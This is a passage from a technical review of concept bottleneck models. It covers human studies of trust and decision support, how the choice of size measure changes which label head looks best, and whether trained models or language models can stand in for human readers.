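Panousis and Marcos asked 50 people to judge whether models had classified birds correctly, based only on the concepts the models had used. Each participant judged 30 examples from a pool of 800, made by running several models on the same 100 images. The screen listed the active concepts with their contributions to the classification, in green for support and red for opposition. Participants answered on a five-point scale, scored from −2 (almost sure the model is wrong) to 2 (almost sure it is right). The researchers defined trust in a model as its average rating.

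| Measure | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 |
| Precision of the active concepts | 0.94 |
| Sparsity | 0.63 |
| Accuracy on the label | −0.47 |

Clarity, which combines the other three measures, had the highest correlation. The correlations for sparsity and accuracy were not statistically significant. But each correlation is computed across models from their average ratings, and the pool of 800 examples from 100 images implies only eight models. The published p-values also match a sample of eight. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the precision correlation runs from roughly 0.70 to 0.99, so the study can't show that Clarity tracks trust better than precision alone does.

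The eight models also fall into two groups. Those with a concept predictor trained on human labels averaged 0.79 for trust and 0.56 for Clarity, while those that scored concepts with CLIP averaged −0.03 and 0.25. Any measure that separates these groups will correlate strongly with trust, even if it ranks the models within each group badly.

Little evidence suggests that people trusted a model more because its concept list was short. Removing sparsity from Clarity left the correlation at 0.97. When the researchers tried different weights for the three components, the combinations that best matched trust gave sparsity the smallest weight. The correctness of the listed concepts apparently mattered more, and people could judge that without understanding the head.

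The trust ratings also measure only how strongly people believed a model was right, and the researchers don't report how often that belief was correct. A person who sees "red bill" listed for a bird with a yellow bill has reason to doubt the model, yet its label may still be correct. The CLIP-based models in the paper's main bird results were between 59% and 83% accurate. If the models in the human study were similarly accurate, an average rating near zero was too pessimistic about their labels.

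### Simulating a sparse and a dense layer

Wong and colleagues ran a simulation task with unnamed features instead of concepts. They compared a dense and a sparse final layer on top of the same image network, so the two layers had the same inputs and differed only in their weights. The annotators saw pictures illustrating what each feature responds to. For the ImageNet category "quill", for example, the features of the sparse layer seemed to respond to feathery textures and to glass bottles in the background.

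In each task, an annotator saw five features that the layer used to recognise a category, with their weights, but not the category's name. The annotator then chose which of three photographs best matched the features. The correct answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for that category, whether or not the model was right.

Across 1,000 tasks, annotators chose correctly 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one. Both figures have a margin of about three points, and guessing would give 33.3%. The results held even when the correct photograph didn't belong to the category, so annotators were following the model's behaviour, not just recognising the object it was supposed to find.

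Part of this advantage arises because five features describe much less of the dense layer, which has 2,048 weights per category, than of the sparse layer, which has only about 20 to 30. Wong and colleagues also measured each layer's accuracy when it used only the ten largest weights for each category. In a standard ImageNet network, the dense layer lost 15.6 points of accuracy and the sparse layer lost 2.5. In a network trained to resist small changes to its images, the dense layer lost 32.2 points and the sparse layer lost 14.2.

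The experiment is still a fair test of what a person could learn in practice, because nobody can study 2,048 features for one category. It supports replacing a dense head with a sparse one, but it doesn't show how sparse the head should be. The sparse layer had several times as many weights per category as an NEC of 5 allows, and annotators saw five features whether the layer was dense or sparse. The task was easier than simulating a CBM head because annotators judged similarity by eye and never calculated a class score, but the features had no names, which made it harder.

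### Deciding with a model's help

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested whether CBMs help people make better decisions. In one study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people classified photographs of birds as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows. The researchers chose emails as a familiar task with somewhat subjective concepts, such as "operational tone", and sparrows as an unfamiliar task with visible concepts, such as "striped chest".

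Each CBM used six concepts, three pointing to one class and three to the other. Participants classified ten items under one of four conditions. One group worked alone, and a second saw only the model's label. A third also saw a box for each concept, blue if the model had detected it and grey if it hadn't. The fourth saw the same boxes and could click on them to change the concepts and see whether the label changed. Every participant with a model saw correct labels for eight items and wrong labels for two. Nobody learned during the task whether their answers were correct.

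| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |

In both studies, people who saw concepts were significantly more accurate than people who worked alone. In the email study, people who saw only the label were also significantly more accurate than those who worked alone, but in the bird study their lead wasn't significant. The three groups with a model did not differ significantly from one another in either study. The groups that saw concepts scored only two or three points above the 80% that someone would have scored by always copying the model's label.

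Concepts could be most valuable when the model is wrong, because they might reveal its mistake. In the email study, people who saw fixed concepts correctly classified 68% of the emails the model got wrong, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label, a difference just large enough to be significant. People who could change the concepts saw the same information, but their advantage over the label-only group on these emails wasn't significant. People who worked without the model did about as well on these emails as people with fixed concepts, so the concepts seem to have protected people from a misleading label without making them better at spotting fraud.

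The bird study did not repeat this result. Based on the published averages, people with fixed concepts correctly classified only about half of the birds that the model got wrong, compared with roughly 55% for the label-only group and about two-thirds for people working alone. None of these differences was significant. When the model was right, people answered correctly 90% of the time with fixed concepts, 85% with only the label and 74% without help. Seeing the concepts may therefore have made people agree with the model more often, whether or not it was right.

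### What happened when people changed the concepts

More than a third of the participants who could change concepts never did so (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the bird study). The others mostly used the feature as intended. Everyone in the interactive groups taken together changed 22% of the wrongly detected concepts and 9% of the correct ones in the email study. In the bird study, the figures were 33% and 5%.

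Changing concepts was associated with better decisions only in the bird study, where people were right on 88% of the birds for which they changed at least one concept and 79% of the others. In the email study, the figures were 82% and 83%. When Bogani and colleagues excluded people who never clicked, the interactive bird group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, significantly above the label-only group's 79%. People who clicked may have been more motivated, but the researchers doubt that this fully explains the result, because excluding non-clickers made no comparable difference in the email study.

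They suggest that interactive concepts help when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify, and people use them. Their two studies can't separate the effects of the task and the concepts, because both differed between the studies. There is some direct evidence that the concepts differed in clarity. When two of the researchers independently marked the concepts in the test items, they agreed on 90% of the marks for birds and 74% for emails.

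The models' errors are another possible explanation. Given the true concept labels, the bird head classified all 59 test photographs correctly, but the full model, which had to detect the concepts itself, was 81.4% accurate. Its mistakes therefore came from the encoder, and a person who corrected the concepts could often fix the label. The email head was about 93% accurate with true concepts, and the full model reached 92.3%. Correcting every email concept would hardly have raised average accuracy, no matter how clear the concepts were or how carefully people read them.

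The concept names shown to participants further complicate the comparison. The bird encoder learned a concept labelled "brown crown" in the original data, but participants saw it as "crested head", described as a tuft of feathers. Similarly, "yellow nape" became an eyebrow colour. The researchers renamed the concepts to make them easier to understand, but the new names referred to a different part or property of the bird. A participant could therefore correct a box according to its name and give the label head a value for a different feature. Such a correction can still lead to the right species if both features happen to distinguish the two sparrows.

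Wrongly detected concepts may also make people reject a correct label. In an exploratory analysis of the bird study, the odds of following a correct label fell by about 28% for each wrong concept among people who could not change the concepts. People who could change them showed no such drop. The difference between the two groups was significant, but neither trend was significant on its own, and no photograph had more than two wrong concepts.

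Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly between the groups. But in both studies, people who had changed concepts were less inclined than the label-only group to agree that the system could outperform a novice. In the bird study, people who could change concepts were more confident in their answers than people who worked alone. In the email study, confidence was similar in all four groups.

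### How far these decisions depend on the head

The head in each study was a logistic regression with six weights and no constant, applied to concept scores between −1 and 1. Its size is close to an NEC of 5 and it would fit on one line, but participants never saw the weights. They learned from the instructions only which class each concept pointed to.

Participants couldn't have simulated the head from the screen, because a blue box didn't show how strongly the model had detected a concept. Suppose a striped chest and a warm-coloured chest both have blue boxes, all other contributions cancel out, and the two weights are equal in size but favour different species. The label then depends on which concept has the higher score. The researchers warned participants that the same boxes could therefore lead to different labels.

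When participants clicked a box, the computer changed that concept's score and recalculated the label. If the model gave "striped chest" a score of −0.5, one click changed it to +1 and a second restored −0.5. People could therefore reverse a concept but not confirm one. Someone who agreed that the stripes were absent could not change an uncertain −0.5 to a definite −1. Participants could explore the head's behaviour by clicking, without reading the head itself. A black-box head with the same six inputs could have offered the same boxes and clicks.

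Participant selection and task simplification also limit how well the accuracy figures apply to real use. The bird study excluded 209 of its 551 recruits, mostly for failing attention checks, and most of those failures were among people working without a model. Those who remained in that group may have been unusually attentive, which would make the model's help look smaller than it was. After the first 400 recruits, the researchers also assigned people to the groups that needed more participants rather than completely at random, although analyzing the first 400 alone gave the same results. The email study removed senders' addresses, a strong clue to fraud, because the model had no concept for them. People who could see the addresses might have needed the model less.

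Earlier experiments that Bogani and colleagues describe were much smaller. Das and colleagues (2023) found that concept-based explanations improved people's performance in two game-like tasks, with 15 participants per condition. Furby and colleagues (2025) let people change the concepts of a CBM while playing Blackjack, with 13 participants per condition. They found some evidence that this helped, particularly when the model was often wrong. But people had to set yes-or-no concepts with continuous sliders, which may have confused them. The experiment also had no group that played without a model.

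Bogani and colleagues also kept the head fixed within each task. Everyone with a model received labels from the same six weights, so differences between the groups come from what people could see and change, not from the head's size or form. Comparing six weights with three, or with a short decision tree over the same concepts, would require giving people different heads while keeping the concept scores and display the same. Wong and colleagues' comparison of two layers comes closest to this design, but the features had no names and both layers were linear.

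## How the choice of measure changes which head looks best

A linear head can be measured by its nonzero weights, a set of rules by its literals and a tree by its leaves. These units differ, so the result of a comparison depends on which counts the researcher chooses. Two small functions show how large the effect can be.

### Two functions in three forms

The three-of-five function outputs "yes" if at least three of five concepts are present. A linear head gives each concept a weight of 1 and outputs "yes" when the weights of the concepts present sum to more than 2.5. A rule head needs one rule for each of the ten ways to choose three concepts from five, for a total of 30 literals. A tree can stop once it has found three concepts present or three absent, but it still has 20 leaves, 12 of them at the full depth of five. Reordering the tests doesn't shrink the tree, because all five concepts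 count equally.

The two-pairs function is "(A and B) or (C and D)". It can be written as two rules with four literals in total, or as the seven-leaf tree from the section on tree depth. No linear head over the four concepts can compute it exactly. Such a head would have to score above its threshold when only A and B are present and when only C and D are present, so its four weights would add up to more than twice the threshold. It would also have to score at or below the threshold with only A and C and with only B and D, so the same weights would add up to at most twice the threshold, which is a contradiction. The best linear head makes one error on the 16 possible inputs. For example, a head with weights of 2, 2, 1 and 1 for A, B, C and D and a threshold of 3.5 fails only when only C and D are present.

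The average path lengths in the table assume that all combinations of concepts are equally common.

| Form | Three of five | Two pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5 nonzero weights | 4 nonzero weights, wrong on 1 of 16 inputs |
| Rules | 10 rules, 30 literals | 2 rules, 4 literals |
| Tree | 20 leaves, depth 5, average path 4.1 | 7 leaves, depth 4, average path 2.6 |

A linear head suits labels that depend on how many concepts are present, and rules suit labels that are positive when any of a few combinations of concepts is present. A dataset dominated by one kind of label will therefore make the head that suits it look more compact.

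Even for a single function, the ranking depends on which measures a paper reports. On the three-of-five function, the linear head has five nonzero weights and the tree has a depth of five, so they tie on those measures. But the tree has 20 leaves, so it is four times as large as the linear head when its size is measured by leaves.

### Counts for one prediction, fidelity and averages

The ranking can also reverse when we measure the length of one prediction's explanation instead of the whole head. On the three-of-five function, the rule behind a "yes" has three literals, the average tree path has about four tests, and the linear sum uses all five concepts. The rule head now looks shortest, although it was the longest to read in full.

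The choice of measure matters most for heads that generate a new rule for each input, such as the Deep Concept Reasoner. In digit addition, this model uses two literals per prediction, but that count excludes the table of 101 rules and the networks that generate them.

The length of the shortest sufficient reason depends only on the function the head computes, not on how the head is written. For the three-of-five function it is always three concepts, whether the head is linear, a tree or a set of rules, so a researcher can't use it to decide which form is easiest to read.

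Fidelity has the opposite bias, because a head that is already a set of rules automatically scores 100%. Suppose the model is the linear head for two pairs, with its one error, and the extracted explanation is the pair of rules. If all inputs are equally common, fidelity is 15/16, or 93.75%. If the two rules were the head itself, fidelity would be 100% for the same printed text. The difference matters to someone who wants to know what the deployed model does, but the rules are equally easy to read in both cases.

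Averages can obscure very poor results for every form of head. A rule head in which 199 species have four literals each and one species has 204 averages five literals per species. The repaired VLG-CBM averages 62% for recognising its bird concepts, but De Santis and colleagues report that the worst tenth of these concepts averaged 45.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing. In their own model, the worst tenth averaged 79%.

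### How a budget of five treats different linear heads

NEC can favour one way of building a head even when all the heads are linear. LM4CV has a dense head, so it can reach an NEC of 5 only by keeping five concepts for the whole dataset, while a sparse head can draw on hundreds at the same NEC.

Srivastava and colleagues compared LM4CV with random directions, using CLIP as the image network for both. The averages cover NECs from 5 to 30.

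| Dataset | Classes | LM4CV, NEC = 5 | Random, NEC = 5 | LM4CV, average | Random, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 53.72% | 67.55% | 69.02% | 77.45% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 14.64% | 29.52% | 36.70% | 47.21% |
| Birds | 200 | 3.63% | 25.37% | 15.25% | 40.13% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 3.77% | 18.04% | 26.65% | 39.63% |

Srivastava and colleagues attribute the low scores to the dense head, which ties each class to every concept, including irrelevant ones. That is a reasonable objection to dense heads, but it doesn't show that LM4CV's concepts mean less than random directions. On birds, the sparse head could choose among 512 random directions, while LM4CV had five concepts in total. LaBo had no way to control its NEC either, but the researchers trained a sparse head on its concept scores, and that head reached 41.97% on birds. Doing the same with a larger set of LM4CV concepts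 would have separated the effect of concept quality from the effect of the dense head. A limit on the number of distinct concepts would reverse the comparison, because LM4CV is designed to work with a short list.

In Mechanistic CBM, the model of De Santis and colleagues, only the measure changes. The model uses a sparse autoencoder to extract concepts from an ordinary image network. The autoencoder is a second network that splits the image network's internal features into many parts, few of which are active at once. A language model that can read images then names the concepts and marks where they appear. The head is linear under both budgets.

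| Dataset | Accuracy, NEC = 5 | Accuracy, NCC = 5 | Concepts used, NEC = 5 | Concepts used, NCC = 5 | Concepts available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72.54% | 73.70% | 253 | 271 | 278 |
| Skin lesions | 69.38% | 72.75% | 29 | 47 | 73 |
| ImageNet | 71.23% | 72.18% | 2,343 | 2,572 | 2,648 |

A paper that compared its own NCC = 5 result with another model's NEC = 5 result would therefore gain one to three points from the choice of measure. On birds, switching from NEC = 5 to NCC = 5 raises Mechanistic CBM's accuracy to 73.70%, the same as its average over the six NEC budgets from 5 to 30.

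NEC also limits the number of concepts, which affects some models more than others. With the seven classes of skin lesion, an NEC of 5 allows at most 35 concepts. Mechanistic CBM has 73 for this dataset and must drop more than half, while the label-free CBM has exactly 35 and doesn't have to drop any.

### Rankings that change with the budget

On ImageNet, the label-free CBM beats the Discover-then-Name model at an NCC of 5 but loses to it when De Santis and colleagues average the results over NCC values from 5 to 30.

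| Model | Image network | NCC = 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | ResNet-50 | 62.20% | 69.08% |
| Discover-then-Name | CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 60.23% | 69.98% |
| Discover-then-Name | CLIP, ResNet-50 | 46.71% | 57.24% |

The two methods also use different image networks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. The label-free CBM uses a network of about 26 million parameters trained on ImageNet itself, while the Discover-then-Name model uses CLIP's ViT-B/16, which has about 86 million. Replacing ViT-B/16 with CLIP's ResNet-50 lowers the Discover-then-Name model's score by more than 13 points at an NCC of 5, far more than the two-point gap between the two methods.

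The results of Srivastava and colleagues contain a similar reversal with the same image network. With CLIP on ImageNet, VLG-CBM leads the label-free CBM by 59.74% to 52.88% at an NEC of 5, and by 62.70% to 62.24% on average. Its lead on the average comes entirely from the budget of 5. Over the other five budgets, from 10 to 30, the label-free CBM has the higher mean, 64.1% to 63.3%. The published table also lists 62.24% as the label-free CBM's average on CIFAR-100, so a copying error is possible and the reversal needs checking.

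On birds, which model ranks first depends on which models are compared. At an NEC of 5, VLG-CBM reaches 75.79% and Mechanistic CBM 72.54%, using image networks of nearly identical accuracy. De Santis and colleagues leave the original VLG-CBM out of their main comparison because its annotation method reveals the species to the concept layer. They include a version with this problem fixed, which scores 69.12% at an NCC of 5, against 73.70% for their own model. Leaving out the original is justified, but neither NEC nor NCC would have revealed the problem with its annotations.

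### Operation count and description length

The operation count measures every form in the same unit, the steps needed for one prediction, but the result depends on what counts as a step. Under the counting rules from the section on human experiments, the linear head for three of five takes 11 operations and the longest path in the tree takes 17. Without node lookups and leaf checks, the tree's count drops to five comparisons, fewer than the linear head's 11 operations. But since all the linear head's weights are 1, a person can skip the multiplications and do only four additions and a comparison, so both forms take five operations.

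The rule head takes 59 operations if the reader checks all 30 literals and combines the results with 29 uses of "and" or "or", but most readers would stop at the first rule that applies. A researcher can count the worst case, the average case or the computer's full trace, and each choice favors a different form of head.

Description length is the number of bits needed to write a head down in an agreed code. It covers the whole head, and it can also charge for mistakes by adding the bits needed to list the inputs that the head gets wrong. For the two functions, one simple code works as follows:

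- In a rule, each literal names a concept, uses one bit for "present" or "absent" and uses another to mark whether the rule ends there. Each rule adds one bit to mark whether another follows.
- In a tree, each node uses one bit to mark it as a test or a leaf. A test then names a concept, and a leaf uses one bit for its label.
- In a linear head, each weight and the threshold take a fixed number of bits.

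Naming one of k concepts takes log₂ k bits, or 2 bits for four concepts and about 2.3 for five. The linear figures for two pairs include 4 bits to identify the one wrong input among 16.

| Form | Three of five | Two pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 140 bits | 18 bits |
| Tree | 103 bits | 32 bits |
| Linear, 8 bits per number | 48 bits | 44 bits |
| Linear, 32 bits per number | 192 bits | 164 bits |

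On the three-of-five task, the linear head has the shortest description if each number takes 8 bits and the longest if each takes 32, even though a person reads the same five weights of 1 in both cases. A published description length should therefore be accompanied by the encoding used to calculate it, and the weights should be no more precise than needed to keep the head's predictions the same.

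A shorter description can also be harder to read. Naming a repeated combination of concepts saves bits, but such names slowed people down in the alien experiments. A dense head with five concepts would also score better on description length than a sparse head with the same number of weights, because the sparse head's description must include which concept each weight belongs to.

### Trained models as stand-in readers

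Another approach gives the simulation task to a machine-learning model instead of a person. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a model on what study participants would see, such as an input and an explanation, together with the correct answers. They then tested the model on new cases. They call these tests SimEvals.

Chen and colleagues compared the trained reader with people on three tasks. In the simulation task, the reader predicts a model's output. In the what-if task, it predicts whether the output would rise if a given feature rose. In the data-error task, it predicts whether average values had replaced some people's real ages in the training data. The human results for the simulation task come from the experiments in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. For the other two tasks, Chen and colleagues recruited 20 people for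 each kind of explanation.

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a small linear model around one input, and Anchors explains the prediction with an if-then rule. SHAP divides the prediction among the features. A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up a separate effect for each feature.

| Task | Explanation | Trained reader | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| Simulation | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
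| Simulation | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| What-if | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| What-if | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| What-if | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| What-if | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Data error | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| Data error | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| Data error | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Data error | Prediction only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

In all three tasks, the explanations that helped the trained reader most also helped people most. Large differences between explanations in the trained reader's results also appeared in people's results, but small ones did not. On what-if questions, the trained reader did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse, though the human difference was not significant. The trained reader's accuracy was also far from people's. Chen and colleagues warn against using the trained reader's accuracy to predict human accuracy, and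 recommend the method for choosing which explanations to test on people.

The method has a more basic problem for label heads, because the concept scores and the complete head are enough to work out the label. A trained reader given both could approach 100% with almost any form of head. In the simulation task, a trained reader reached 99.8% with LIME after only 32 training examples. Such a test could reveal that a top-five list omits most of what decides the label, but not whether 1,000 weights are harder to use than a tree of depth eight.

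### Language models as stand-in readers

Language models can do the same job without being trained for each study. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used them to compare ways of finding concepts inside text classifiers. The language model reads a description of the task. Depending on the test, it also reads the concepts that matter most for each class and some examples with the classifier's predictions. It then predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts, which come without explanations. Its score is the share of those outputs it predicts correctly.

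Running more than 24,000 settings with GPT-4o-mini cost about $7. GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5 ranked the methods similarly, and all three put the same one first. Methods with higher fidelity and lower complexity also tended to score higher. But people might rank the methods differently. Poché and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models' results tracked those of people, but acknowledge that nobody has proved that the rankings would match for these methods.

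When GPT-4o-mini could see the real class names, it predicted the classifier's output no better with explanations than without them, apparently because it could classify the text itself and assume the classifier would agree. Explanations clearly helped once labels such as "Class_0" replaced names such as "surgeon".

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated the tests with newer language models and found problems with both versions. They chose test texts so that the classifier was right on half and wrong on half, which means a reader who always gave the true label would score 50%. Language models that saw only the task and the class names, with no examples or explanations, scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Presumably, these were errors that another language model would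 also make.

Explanations added little. On one set of biographies, one method described dentists with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another gave academic words such as "Professor" as evidence against the class, yet both scored 71.2%. Three of the four language models did slightly better with explanations, and the fourth did worse. The gains were clearest on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where the reader's own knowledge helped less.

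Hiding the class names created a different shortcut. The researchers added a deliberately uninformative method that used the class names as its "concepts", so its explanation for Class_0 was "surgeon". It beat every real method, although it revealed nothing about how the classifier worked. A CBM could score well in the same way if it had a concept that meant little more than "Laysan albatross".

The language models in the 2026 tests had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason step by step before answering. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at solving the task without them.

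A test of a label head can prevent readers from guessing the answer from the input or the names by giving them concept scores instead of a photograph or text, and neutral names such as "concept 12" and "class B". The answer then depends only on the head. The remaining task is mostly arithmetic and logic, and language models are a doubtful substitute for people here because a model that can run a program multiplies 1,000 weights as reliably as five. Language models may be more useful before a human study, for finding faults in a printed head such as rules that contradict each other, inputs that no rule covers, or thresholds rounded to impossible values.

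### A reporting protocol

None of these measures works for every form of head and every task, so comparing heads requires applying several of them under the same conditions. The following steps would make results from different kinds of head comparable.

1. Train every head on the same saved concept scores from the same image network, and state whether the scores are continuous or yes-or-no. Changes before the head can outweigh any difference between heads. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the commercial models that named, marked and merged their concepts with open ones, ImageNet accuracy at an NCC of 5 fell from 72.18% to 56.76%, although the head was still a sparse linear layer.

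2. Report size for the whole head, for one class and for one prediction, using the counts in the table below. For each average, add the value for the largest tenth of classes or predictions. Simplify rules before counting them, and say which simplifier did it.

| Form | Whole head | One class | One prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Nonzero weights, distinct concepts | NEC | NCC for the predicted class, operations |
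| Rules | Rules, literals, distinct concepts | Literals per class | Literals in the rule that applies, operations |
| Tree | Leaves, distinct concepts | Paths that lead to the class | Path length, operations |

3. Plot accuracy against at least two of these measures, at sizes chosen before seeing the results. Description length can serve as a common axis if the paper gives the code. Include the same head without a size limit, so that readers can see what the limit costs. If the rules come from a neural head, plot their fidelity too, beside that of a rule that always gives the most common label.

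4. Repeat the curve with random concepts, using as many as the real model has, so that neither head has more to choose from. Where the two curves meet, accuracy no longer gives any evidence that the names matter.

5. Test simulation with people. Give each participant one kind of head, a set of concept scores and neutral class names, and record both accuracy and time. Add some what-if questions. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases in which the classifier is wrong, since those show whether a reader is following the model or just solving the task. For label heads, cases in which two heads disagree serve the same purpose. With 200 species, the test can cover a handful of them, but the paper should then claim only that people can read that part of the head.

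Such a test can be fairly small. In the operation-count experiment, 77% of people simulated a tree correctly and 64% a logistic regression. Detecting a gap of that size four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 190 answers per head if each comes from a different person. If each person answers ten questions, and answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the test needs about 530 answers per head, from 53 people.
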